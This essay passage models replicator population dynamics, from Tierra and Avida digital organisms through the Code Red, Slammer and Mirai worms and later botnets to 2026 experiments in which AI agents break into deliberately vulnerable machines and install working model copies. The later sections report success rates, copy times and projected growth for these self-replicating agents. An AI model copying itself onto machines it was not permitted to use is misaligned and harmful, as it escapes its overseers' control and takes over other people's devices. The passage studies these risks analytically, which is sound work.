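Parasites could also preserve variety among their hosts. Ray started a community with 20 self-copying programs of different lengths, and after 30 million steps only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite, 16 types were left after 35 million steps, including the parasite. He reports only one run of each kind, so chance may account for part of the difference.

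### Avida: separate resources that run out

Tierra's programs competed for the same memory and processor time. Avida, a later platform for digital organisms, has a fixed number of places, and each new program erases the occupant of the place it moves into. Avida also lets experimenters supply additional resources. A program can speed up its processor by performing logical operations on numbers that Avida provides, and each operation draws on its own resource. Every program also receives enough basal energy to copy itself without performing any of these operations.

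In earlier experiments the rewards never ran out, so a program received the same reward for a task no matter how many others performed it. One type usually dominated. In *Evolution of stable ecosystems in populations of digital organisms* (2002), Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria studied populations in which programs could use up the resources, so each program received less as more of them performed the same task.

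Chow, Wilke and colleagues, in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), used this arrangement to test how the supply of resources affects the number of types. They provided nine resources for nine tasks and varied the inflow of each from 0.1 to 100,000 units per update, Avida's unit of time. Each run had room for 3,000 programs and began with copies of one program that could perform none of the tasks. New programs went to random places, so no type could avoid competition by keeping to its own area. At each level of supply, they ran 25 populations for 400,000 updates, then used family trees to sort the programs into types.

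Diversity peaked at intermediate resource inflow. Runs usually had one type at an inflow of 0.1, an average of about 3.5 at 10, and about three at 100 and 1,000. At the highest inflow, a single fast-copying type dominated. No run produced more than six types, although there were nine resources, because most types used several resources and some tasks were hard to evolve.

In a simplified example, 3,000 programs each perform task A or task B, and the programs performing each task share 300 units of that task's resource per round. One unit doubles a program's speed, no program can absorb more than one unit, and performing a task slows a program by 5%. If 2,900 programs perform A, each gets about 0.1 units. The 100 that perform B get a full unit each, copy themselves almost twice as fast and spread until both groups are equally large. With 3,000 units or more of each resource, every program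 gets a full unit, so being rare brings no advantage and the programs that copy themselves fastest take over. With only 0.03 units of each resource, even a program that is alone in performing a task gains 3% in speed but loses 5%, so programs that perform no task do best.

If both tasks drew on one shared pool, every program would receive the same amount however rare its type was, so nothing would help a type recover from low numbers.

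To test whether each type could recover from low numbers, Chow and colleagues took a community of six types, switched off mutation and reintroduced each type in small numbers among the other five. Each type increased and the community returned to the same proportions every time, which meets the strict definition of coexistence.

The types also coexisted for far longer than a slow takeover would take. *Speciation in Digital Organisms* (Chow, 2005), a doctoral thesis on the same system, describes a run in which four types kept to the same resources from update 130,000 until the end at update 400,000. That is about 32,000 generations, at the rate given in *Evolving ecosystems can change more than previously thought* (2013). A type that fell behind by 1% per generation would have dropped from half of the 3,000 places to a single copy in about 800 generations.

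Separate resources do not protect a slow type from every faster one, because the types still share the places. In the example above, being rare can at most double a program's speed. A rival that copied itself three times as fast would therefore displace the programs that perform B without using their resource, since it could live partly on basal energy. Without basal energy or a limit on absorption, a type that copied ten times as fast would become ten times as numerous, with about 2,727 programs to the slower type's 273. At a thousand times the speed, it would leave only three places for the slower type, which would probably soon die out by chance. Small numbers had a similar effect in Chow's thesis, where populations well below 300 programs supported fewer types.

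A niche can also outlast the type that occupies it. In *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013), experimenters reduced Avida communities to as few as one organism and let them evolve again. In the long run, the average number of types was the same as before, and the populations used the same resources. But the types kept changing, even in communities that had already evolved for 500,000 updates. Likewise, a niche for a modest agent would not guarantee that any particular agent in it survives.

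### When one agent can enter every niche

In Avida, a program acquired a new task only when copying errors happened to produce the right code, often after thousands of generations. An agent built on a general-purpose AI model, and all its copies, may be able to switch from translating to programming within minutes. If one type can work in every niche, separate resources will not necessarily keep several types in existence.

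Chow tested part of this objection by starting new runs with generalists, programs that already performed all nine tasks because they had evolved in an environment that rewarded versatility. With limited resources, their descendants dropped tasks and specialised. Each task took time to perform, so a program that dropped one that brought little reward could copy itself sooner. The number of types again peaked at intermediate resource supply, and one run ended with four types that shared no resource.

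A general-purpose agent might not face this tradeoff, because being able to program need not slow its translation. Its copies could also move to whichever niche offered the most resources, so no niche would stay underused for long. A specialist could then survive only by getting more out of its niche than the general agent did, which is the R* rule applied to each niche separately. Suppose the general agent occupies eight chips and completes ten tasks of any kind an hour, or 1.25 per chip. A small agent that completes two translations an hour on one chip can keep that niche. If the general agent improves to 20 tasks an hour, it completes 2.5 per chip and displaces the translator.

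Chow also introduced types from one Avida community into another in 350 trials, none of which eliminated more than one resident type. To predict which resident was most at risk, Chow listed how often each type performed each of the nine tasks, treated the lists a and b of two types as vectors, and calculated the angle θ between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

An angle of zero means that both types perform the tasks in the same proportions, and 90 degrees means that they share none. When a resident disappeared, it was usually the one at the smallest angle to the newcomer. But a generalist that performs all nine tasks equally often is 71 degrees from any specialist, so it looks like a weak competitor. This measure is reasonable for a program that must divide its time in fixed proportions, but it would be misleading for an agent that can put all its copies on one task.

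### Programs that steal energy

Avida's programs used up one another's resources but could not steal from one another directly. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) allowed stealing and tested whether programs that did not steal could last. The experiment started with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each, written in a modified version of the machine code of the Z80, an early home-computer processor. In each round, every program received 24 units of energy and was paired with another program. Each instruction used one unit, and the program with more energy was more likely to execute the next one. Self-copying programs emerged from the random bytes. They reproduced by overwriting their partners, so every birth destroyed another program.

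An instruction called STEAL took energy from the partner but gave the thief only 80% of it. Suppose copying uses 11 units of energy and a theft removes 16 from the victim. If neither program steals, each gains 13 in the round. If only one steals, it gains 25.8 and its partner loses 3. If both steal, each gains 9.8. Stealing therefore leaves a program with more energy whatever its partner does, although both end up with less than if neither had stolen.

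In populations where partners met at random and energy was equal, theft nevertheless fell to low levels. One reason is that a thief can exhaust the energy it needs for copying. Let ε be the energy each program receives, L the number of copying steps, δ the amount stolen per step and α the share that reaches the thief. Each step then uses up 1 + (1 − α)δ units of the pair's combined energy, and the thief runs out before it finishes if

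2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ)

With ε = 24, L = 11 and α = 0.8, this happens when δ exceeds about 16.8. In a test without mutation, theft did decline sharply between δ = 16 and δ = 32.

However, thieves rarely disappeared. In a wider set of runs, they averaged between 7.5% and 31% of the population, depending on how much each theft took. They did about as well when each theft took 64 units as when it took 16. The formula alone does not explain this, because it assumes a theft at every copying step, and an evolved program can steal less often. Thieves also did not become consistently more common when a larger share of the stolen energy reached them.

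Jha and colleagues found a further cause in a simpler model, which compares programs' energy and makes the one with more energy more likely to copy itself. Programs that steal take over if theft comes before this comparison, because they can use their gains immediately. If the comparison comes first, programs that do not steal take over, because they build up larger reserves among themselves. An AI agent that could immediately spend stolen money on more hardware would have the same advantage as a program that steals before the comparison.

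The results also depended on which programs met and how the energy was distributed. When some places received much more energy than others, populations whose programs met random partners declined into simple programs with little energy, while populations whose programs met only their neighbours did well. In a variant where each theft took a fixed 16 units, the richer program always went first, and programs with more than about half the maximum energy received no further energy from the environment. Under these rules, stealing spread through a large part of the population.

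The programs that did not steal still copied themselves over their partners whenever they could. Their success shows that a type can last without wasting shared energy, but not that it can last if it stops copying once it has enough. Theft between AI agents may also destroy much less than theft between these programs. Jha and colleagues left out the case α = 1, in which the thief receives everything its victim loses, because theft then does not reduce the shared supply. A contest over machines may be closer to that case, since a captured chip works as well for its new user as for the old one.

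## Computer worms: copies in seconds and rivalry for the same machines

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between machines over a network without anyone's help. Unlike the programs in Tierra and Avida, worms have spread across the real internet, on machines whose owners did not want them. A worm can infect a machine only if the machine's software has a weakness the worm can exploit. These vulnerable machines are the worm's habitat, and each infected one runs a copy.

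Researchers who monitor internet traffic measured the Slammer and Mirai outbreaks especially well. Slammer had no rival when it spread in 2003, and its copies multiplied within seconds. Mirai spread more slowly in 2016, but dozens of variants soon competed for the same devices.

### Random search and logistic growth

Slammer and an earlier worm, Code Red, looked for new machines by trying internet addresses at random. Suppose that V of the internet's A addresses belong to vulnerable machines, that I of these machines already hold a copy, and that each copy tries s addresses per second. An attempt reaches a free machine with probability (V − I)/A, so

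dI/dt = sI(V − I)/A

This is logistic growth with a carrying capacity of V and a growth rate r of sV/A. Both depend on V, so if owners repair half of the vulnerable machines, the carrying capacity halves, and so does the growth rate, because each attempt is half as likely to succeed.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a logistic curve to Code Red's spread among web servers on 19 July 2001. In the early hours, each infected server found about 1.8 others an hour. The number of copies had almost levelled off by midnight UTC, when the worm stopped spreading, as its author had programmed it to. When it resumed on 1 August, each infected server found only about 0.7 others an hour. The program had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to slightly less than 40% of what it had been.

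An earlier version of Code Red, which appeared on 13 July, copied itself easily but never reached many machines. A programming error made all its copies work through the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly repeated attempts that older ones had already made, and the worm spread at a steady pace instead of exponentially. The version of 19 July corrected the error. CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, counted more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak.

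### Slammer: one limit on speed and another on numbers

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, among machines running Microsoft database software. It was 376 bytes long, about a tenth the size of Code Red. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, estimate that each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second early on. Slammer sent copies as fast as each machine's connection allowed, whereas Code Red spent most of its time waiting for replies.

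An earlier report by the same group, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second, based on an estimate that each copy infected seven machines a minute. Strictly, 8.5 seconds is about how long one copy took to produce another. If every new copy starts spreading at once, continuous growth at that rate doubles the population in about 5.9 seconds. Both figures are much shorter than Code Red's doubling time, which the group puts at 37 minutes.

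At one doubling every 8.5 seconds, a single copy becomes 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. Slammer's growth followed the logistic curve closely at first. After about three minutes, the worm was trying more than 55 million addresses a second. Growth then slowed because many networks had no bandwidth left, and some networks shut down under the load. Copies at the same site shared one connection, so a new copy mostly took capacity from those already there. About 14,000 copies running at the early average speed could have tried the same number of addresses per second.

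Once the network can carry only B attempts per second in total, the equation becomes

dI/dt = B(V − I)/A

Additional copies no longer speed up the spread, so growth is no longer exponential, but infections continue until I reaches V. The bandwidth B determines how long this takes but not the final number of infected machines, which depends only on how many are vulnerable.

Slammer reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. If it had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds until it ran short of machines, it would have reached 90% of 75,000 in just under three minutes, according to the logistic equation. Saturated networks therefore delayed it by about seven minutes at most. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and think the true number was larger. Even so, Slammer probably infected fewer machines than Code Red, although by the group's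 figures it doubled about 260 times as fast.

People removed hardly any copies in those ten minutes. Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, which eased the load on networks but came too late to prevent infections. Moore and colleagues conclude that only automatic defences can stop a worm that spreads this fast.

### Mirai: from an open field to a crowded one

Mirai infected cheap networked devices such as security cameras, video recorders and home routers. Its operators controlled them together as a botnet and used them to flood websites with traffic. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed it for seven months, mainly by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for its attempts to spread.

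Mirai emerged on 1 August 2016 and infected about 11,000 devices in ten minutes and 64,500 in 20 hours. The reported doubling time of 75 minutes is far too long to explain the first ten minutes, but Mirai's operators could start a botnet from a prepared list of devices, which may account for the burst. After that, a copy usually reported each vulnerable device it found to a central server, and a separate program installed the new copy from there. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that this central step, or the devices' weak processors and slow connections, may have slowed Mirai's growth.

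| Worm | Reported early doubling time | Machines infected | What limited its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | at least 75,000 | bandwidth |
| Code Red (2001) | 37 minutes | more than 359,000 | waiting for replies |
| Mirai (2016) | 75 minutes | about 600,000 at its peak | possibly weak devices or central servers |

The slowest of the three worms reached the most machines. Each worm needed a different kind of machine, and some kinds were more common than others, so the slowest worm's lead was not due to its speed. Still, the comparison shows that a worm's speed is a poor guide to how many machines it will eventually reach.

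The limit on Mirai's population also changed over time. The number of infected devices stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 in September 2016, then briefly rose to 600,000 in late November, after one variant became able to infect another type of home router. Deutsche Telekom soon repaired its customers' routers, and the total fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Between September and February, networks where infections fell lost about 233,000 infected devices, while the others gained 10,500. One Colombian provider lost 98.5% of its infections, which suggests that some network operators had intervened.

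The competition intensified after 30 September 2016, when Mirai's source code became public and other criminals started their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. They estimated each botnet's relative size from how often customers of a large US internet provider looked up the addresses of that botnet's control servers. The original botnet led in late September and early October, but two newer ones had overtaken it by mid-October. Frequent changes to the program did not guarantee success. The botnet with the most lookups showed no sign of such changes, while one that developed rapidly ranked 19th of 33.

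All these variants could infect many of the same devices. Once on a device, a copy shut down rival programs, including other versions of Mirai, and closed the route it had used to get in. Restarting the device erased the copy and usually left the device vulnerable again.

### Using up a resource and expelling a rival

In what ecologists call exploitation competition, one type harms another by using up what both need. Bacteria in a chemostat compete this way, and so did Slammer's copies when they shared a connection. In interference competition, one type attacks its rival directly or keeps it away from the resource, as Mirai's variants did.

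The difference matters most to a newcomer. A few cells of a bacterial strain that can live on less nutrient will eventually displace a full population of another strain, which cannot stop them from feeding. But if a program has closed a device to others, a rival cannot take it over until the device restarts, even if the rival is more efficient or copies itself faster. Expulsion therefore favours the current holder only if it can keep newcomers out. In Tilman's grassland model, newcomers can expel the holder, so it has no such advantage.

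In the doctoral thesis *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Griffioen (2022) measured how often control of devices changed. The study's 7,500 decoys, which imitated vulnerable devices, recorded 300 million infection attempts. Griffioen used a flaw in Mirai's random number generator to work out when each infection had begun. Across 39 variants and some 200,000 devices, about 27,200 devices a day became infected and about 26,800 lost their infection. Of the new infections, 88.5% were on devices that had been infected before, so variants grew mostly by reinfecting devices they had lost or taking over each other's. Griffioen calls the contest largely a zero-sum game.

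Only about 28,000 devices changed from one variant to another during the study, while 175,000 never hosted more than one. With this much turnover, variants could have replaced one another within days. If 13% of devices became free each day and one variant infected them all, it would hold half the pool after about five days.

One reason is that the variant that previously held a device often reinfected it first. Reinfection by the same variant took 1.5 hours on average, compared with 33 hours for all reinfections. The central servers recorded the devices that copies had found, so an operator could reinstall a copy without searching again. Griffioen suspects, but could not prove, that some operators also noticed when a device dropped out.

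Faster rivals can erode this advantage. Suppose that the previous holder of a device takes 1.5 hours on average to return and that its rivals together take 33 hours to find it, with both times varying at random. A rival then arrives first only about 4% of the time. This rises to 31% if the rivals become ten times faster, and to 82% if they become a hundred times faster. The previous holder's advantage therefore depends on a limit to how fast its rivals spread, while a program that never leaves the device doesn't need that limit.

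Larger botnets were quicker to take over devices that another variant had held. The correlation between a botnet's size and the time it needed to gain new devices was −0.50, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. A botnet with more copies makes more attempts, so it would be expected to gain devices faster even if each copy did no better. Larger botnets tended to have slightly weaker growth overall, and holding many machines did not lead to a runaway takeover.

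Variants also did not always expel their rivals. About 8.9% of infected devices hosted more than one variant at once, because many versions had inherited an oversight from the original program that left some devices open. The variants MASUTA and SORA did not have this oversight, and Griffioen found no rivals running alongside them.

Griffioen's *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, on which that part of the thesis draws, argues that Mirai and its variants would die out if operators did not keep installing copies from central servers. The thesis puts the number of new infections per infection at 1.0033. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each copy leaves about one successor in any full habitat with a steady population, as Tierra's programs did once memory was full. It is a poor guide to how fast Mirai would spread among uninfected devices. Almost all variants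 relied on central servers to install new copies, which is stronger evidence for the paper's argument.

### Rival botnets in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, US authorities came close to running an experiment in removing one competitor when they seized the control servers of a botnet called RapperBot and arrested its alleged leader. As many as 95,000 devices became available, and other operators raced to take them. A rival botnet called Aisuru captured more than a quarter of them, according to the Google engineer Damian Menscher, quoted in Law in Action's *Overlords of the Internet*.

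FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* reports that Aisuru grew from about 50,000 active devices a day to 200,000 within weeks. A quarter of 95,000 is about 24,000, so the freed devices can explain only part of the increase unless Aisuru captured far more than a quarter of them. XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* put the botnet's total size at around 300,000 devices in 2025, while Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime, reported in October that it had spread to at least 700,000. These figures do not form a growth curve, because the number of devices active each day differs from the total ever infected.

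Aisuru's operators also ran a second botnet, Kimwolf. Unit 42, a security research team, describes the two botnets as separate programs, with Aisuru running on Linux devices and Kimwolf on Android television boxes. But *Kimwolf Botnet*, an entry in an online threat database, reports that both ran on the same infected devices between September and November 2025. Because the same people controlled both, they had little reason to make one expel the other.

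Kimwolf grew mainly by reaching machines that its rivals could not. A researcher at the network company Lumen described these devices to CyberScoop as an "untapped population". Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* puts Kimwolf at about 800,000 devices by mid-October 2025, and Krebs on Security reported more than two million in January 2026. This was a much larger gain than Aisuru made from RapperBot's devices. An established botnet with many rivals can gain more from access to a new type of machine than from faster copying.

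Most vulnerable devices were uninfected. Lumen's researchers were tracking more than 30 separate botnets that criminals used to disguise their traffic, most of which regularly had over 100,000 victims a day. CyberScoop also reports an estimate that more than a billion devices were vulnerable. If each of the 30 botnets held 100,000 devices, together they would hold 0.3% of that number. Some of the services behind them cooperated. But each botnet can reach only some kinds of device, so competition can be fierce for one kind while almost no devices of another kind are infected. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* describes operators removing rivals from the devices they hold.

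### Strains that copied slowly or stopped

None of these studies reports a strain that survived among faster-copying rivals on the same machines because it copied slowly or stopped once it had enough copies. Some strains did persist with a built-in limit or in small numbers, but for other reasons.

Code Red stopped spreading for part of every month. Some infected machines had wrong clocks, so a few copies stayed active through each pause and restarted the outbreak. On 4 August 2001 an unrelated worm called Code Red II began to infect the same kind of server, and for a while it suppressed the original. But its author had programmed it to end on 1 October, and the original kept returning each month. Staniford and colleagues could not fully explain how the two worms affected each other. The original outlasted Code Red II because Code Red II removed itself, so this case gives little reason to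 expect a bounded agent to outlast a rival that has no end date.

Smaller Mirai variants survived by specialising. MASUTA had 810 infected devices before it gained access to an old type of video recorder and took over 2,645 more devices in Vietnam in a single day. A more recent botnet, KadNap, infects mostly Asus routers. Black Lotus Labs, Lumen's research group, had watched it grow since August 2025 to more than 14,000 devices, a small fraction of Kimwolf's total. Both botnets infected a kind of device that few others used, and neither is known to have limited its own growth.

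A low loss rate also helped. In one large network, two Mirai variants lasted only 106 and 32 minutes on average before the device restarted, and Griffioen thinks the programs often caused the crash. Another program, Hajime, stayed nine times as long as the average for that network. In the nest-box model, a type that keeps its places nine times as long can copy itself at one-ninth the rate and still replace its losses at the same share of empty places. This is the clearest way a slow-copying worm could compete, though Hajime is an example only of the longer stay, not of slower copying.

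Fast spread can increase losses by attracting attention. Slammer revealed itself by overloading networks, and Moore and colleagues note that if it had gone quiet after ten minutes, people might never have found many of the infected machines. In October 2025, Aisuru's operators moved partway towards a less conspicuous business when they began renting out infected devices to carry other people's traffic. They did not limit the botnet's size, however, and in March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the servers behind four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf, that had together infected more than three million devices. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* describes how the operators scrambled to recover and then began looking for new devices inside local networks.

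## AI agents copied between computers in the 2026 experiments

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long. An AI agent that copies itself has to move its model's weights, which in one experiment came to about 119 gigabytes, some 300 million times as much. The copy also needs a machine with enough memory to run it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study for Palisade Research, reports how often agents manage this and how long they take. Palisade is a lab that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a related study on cheap household devices. In both studies, the agents gained access to test machines that the researchers had deliberately left vulnerable.

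### From separate tasks to a working copy

Earlier tests measured the parts of self-replication separately. Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench (2025), a set of 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights, starting copies on other machines, and keeping them running for long periods. They concluded that the five models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the parts and were improving rapidly. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which published the tests, reported that models dealt well with companies that rent out computing but struggled to start copies on the rented machines and to keep access to them. It also cautioned that a model could pass every task and still fail at the whole sequence.

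Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence by giving an agent a single instruction to take control of a second machine, set up a complete copy of a model and its supporting software there, and check that the copy answered requests. Nobody helped the agent after that. An attempt counted as a success once the copy answered.

The open Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models have no access to theirs, so they installed the larger Qwen model. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure skill at copying a model, which is only part of self-replication.

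| Model | Weights it installed | Working copies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
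| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |

These counts leave out runs where the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and, with refusals included, produced a working copy in only 7%. The criterion is also looser than Crawley and Tanaka's, which counts a copy only if it can help add more copies. When the agent also had to start its copy on the next target, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs, or 6%.

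Agents usually found it easier to get into the second machine than to get a copy running there. Opus 4 took control of the machine in every run, and GPT-5 did so in 96% of the runs it did not refuse, but together they produced only two working copies. Most of their attempts failed while the agent was moving the weights or starting the model. Air and colleagues attribute the typical late failure to transfers timing out and agents exceeding their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

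Better tools may remove much of this difficulty. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes another prototype that had ready-made tools for the copying steps. It completed those steps in 88% of cases but gained access in only about half of its attempts, for an overall success rate of about 37%. A type whose copies often fail to start could spread much faster once somebody writes a good installation script.

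### How long one copy takes

Each copy in Palisade's experiment took 30 to 60 minutes. A more capable agent could save some of that time, but not all of it, because the new machine has to receive 119 gigabytes of weights. That takes 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. Some agents, unprompted, downloaded the weights from a public website instead of sending them from the first machine. This leaves the first machine's connection free, so several copies can start at once, but each new machine still has to receive the whole file.

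The essay *personality self replicators* considers agents that consist of a few text files and rely on a model running elsewhere. Such an agent can copy itself almost instantly because only the text files have to move, but the company that supplies the model can cut it off.

To test whether copies could copy themselves again, Air and colleagues saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and started the next round from them. The success rate fell from 19% in the first round to 9% in the second and 6% in the third. At those rates, a chain with one attempt per round would complete all three rounds about once in a thousand tries.

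The copies had the same weights as the original, and each round used a different target, so this decline does not necessarily mean that the copies were getting worse. Agents took control of the target in 64% of runs in the first round, 94% in the second and 96% in the third, but in the last two rounds they failed more often after taking control. Each copy also inherited whatever configuration the previous agent had improvised, which may have made the next installation harder. The numbers are also small, with only six copies from 94 attempts in the third round.

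In a separate test on rented machines, Qwen3.6-27B spread from Canada to the United States, Finland and India after a single instruction. It made three successive copies in 2 hours 41 minutes, or one about every 54 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy was working and could have continued. This generation time comes from a single successful run, so it is not known how often such attempts would succeed.

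### The calculation behind 13,000 copies

At one copy every 54 minutes, a single chain adds 13 copies in twelve hours. Palisade also published a simulator in which every copy keeps making more. It uses the measured times and success rates and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in this simulation. That is 13.7 doublings, or one doubling every 53 minutes.

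A short formula comes close to this result. If every copy makes one attempt in each period T and succeeds with probability p, then a single agent grows to

N(t) = (1 + p)^(t/T)

If each round of copying takes 45 minutes (T), the middle of the measured range, there are 16 rounds in twelve hours. At a success rate (p) of 81%, the number of agents grows by a factor of 1.81¹⁶, or about 13,300. This factor depends heavily on p.

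| Success rate per attempt | Doubling time | Population after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (Opus 4.6) | 53 minutes | 13,300 |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 1.8 hours | 100 |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B, first round) | 3 hours | 16 |
| 6% (Qwen3.5-122B, third round) | 9 hours | 2 or 3 |

The first row uses Opus 4.6's 81% success rate, but the copies Opus installed ran Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded at most 19% of the time. If the original agent kept Opus's success rate and each copy had Qwen's, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours. Growth at the top rate would require copies as capable as Opus 4.6.

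Hardware is the other difficulty. Each copy of Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100s, Nvidia chips for data centres, and a pair rents for $5 to $8 an hour. The 13,000 copies would therefore need 26,000 chips, which would rent for $65,000 to $104,000 an hour, and both figures would double within 53 minutes. Another twelve hours at the same pace would produce about 170 million copies on 340 million chips. Palisade's researchers call the simulation an upper limit. It gives an estimate of the growth rate r under favourable conditions, but it has no carrying capacity because its targets never run out.

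A machine with two H100s also has room for only one copy of this size, because the weights fill about three-quarters of the GPUs' 160 gigabytes of memory. A second copy would have to shut down the first, as Mirai's variants did, or find another machine.

None of the experiments had two types of agent compete for the same machines, but the measured rates give a rough idea of how such a competition would begin. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B both run on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. Assuming both take equally long over each attempt, the formula gives about 100 agents of the first type after twelve hours, starting from one, and about seven of the second. This difference comes entirely from how often an attempt succeeds. The success rates are based on 16 successes for one model and four for the other, so the true gap could be considerably smaller.

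### A copy spread over fifteen television boxes

Few of the machines that worms infect contain data-centre chips, so Anthropic asked whether an AI model could run on the cheap devices that botnets already use. It published its report, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, on 12 October 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) credits the report to William Zhou and Daniel Freeman.

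They connected 15 off-brand Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran Google's open model Gemma4-26B across them because no single box had enough memory. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or fewer than 20 words a minute (a token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word).

The team also tested whether a small model could prepare unfamiliar hardware to run a model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine types of machine. When each generation left notes for the next, the model's success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. Copies can inherit what earlier copies learned, so the growth rate can rise as the population spreads, without any change in the weights.

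The researchers tested the whole sequence on eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open model they tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each of them. If someone had switched off that server, the spread would have stopped, much as Tierra's parasites stopped multiplying when they ran out of hosts.

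The models that could complete the sequence did not fit on the devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models below 30 billion parameters could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete them all in order. Anthropic extrapolated from past gains in general ability and projected that a model of this size could complete the sequence by the end of 2026. That projection covers ability on a simplified test, not the speed of the devices.

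Slow copying seriously limits how fast agents could spread on television boxes. Anthropic estimates that setting up a new copy at the boxes' speed would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B. If every attempt succeeded, a population of the larger model would double every three to six days, which is 80 to 170 times as long as in Palisade's simulation. Moving the weights takes up much of the time needed to make a copy on data-centre chips. On television boxes, most of the time goes into generating the agent's reasoning and commands, so faster devices would shorten it almost in proportion. Anthropic also describes the doubling time as a matter of days, and CoinGape's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models May Soon Be Capable of Self-Replication* adds that the devices must be able to reach one another.

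### How large such a population could become

As a rough ceiling, the Kimwolf botnet's two million or more devices could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B, at 15 boxes per copy. Anthropic estimates that together these copies would do about as much work as 40 H100s. Palisade's simulated population has a tenth as many copies but 650 times as many chips. Lo and Zhao count population in units of compute, and by that measure the television boxes hardly matter, despite holding far more copies.

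A population of agents that doubles every 28 hours, the fastest speed, would pass two million in about 24 days. Tom's Hardware calculates that preparing two million devices at that speed would take about 6,300 years of agents' work. That total is correct, but it overstates the obstacle because the copies would share the work. For the larger model, the 17 doublings from one copy to 133,000 would take between seven weeks and three and a half months.

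Over such a period, removal can slow a replicator's spread. La Nouvelle Tribune cites figures on Mirai from an internet provider that cut off infected customers until they cleaned their devices. Within 14 days, 92% of these customers' infections were gone, compared with 74% among customers who received no notice. At steady rates, these figures give a loss rate m of 0.18 a day with quarantine and 0.10 without. Infections then halve every 3.8 days or every 7.2 days, and a population grows only if it would double in less time than that without removal. For a replicator that doubles every three to six days, the provider's policy could determine whether it spreads or dies out.

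A copy that depends on 15 boxes is also fragile. At the lower of the two loss rates, a group of 15 loses its first box after about 17 hours on average, long before the larger model could finish preparing a successor. The model would have to keep replacing boxes while it worked. On this hardware, birth rates still slow the model's spread, because copying is slow enough for ordinary losses to keep up with it.

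Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before a company detects an intruder. If removal took about that long in Palisade's case, the removal rate m would be roughly 0.1 a day. A population that doubles every 53 minutes grows at a rate of 19 a day, so it would run out of machines before removals noticeably slowed its spread.

A real replicator might load weights on only some of the machines it controls, using ordinary code for routine work and a model only for problems the code cannot handle. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's researchers on other possibilities, including a model that breaks into data centres "at a high pace", which their experiments did not demonstrate.

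### What the sceptics dispute

Security experts question how much results on such easy targets show. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the outcome to look far less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues concede that their targets lacked the defences of real systems and that they told the agent which machine to attack. They reply that the hacking skills of AI models are advancing independently, and that their contribution concerns the copying that follows a break-in. This is a fair defence of the generation time they measured, but it doesn't justify using their 81% success rate to predict success elsewhere.

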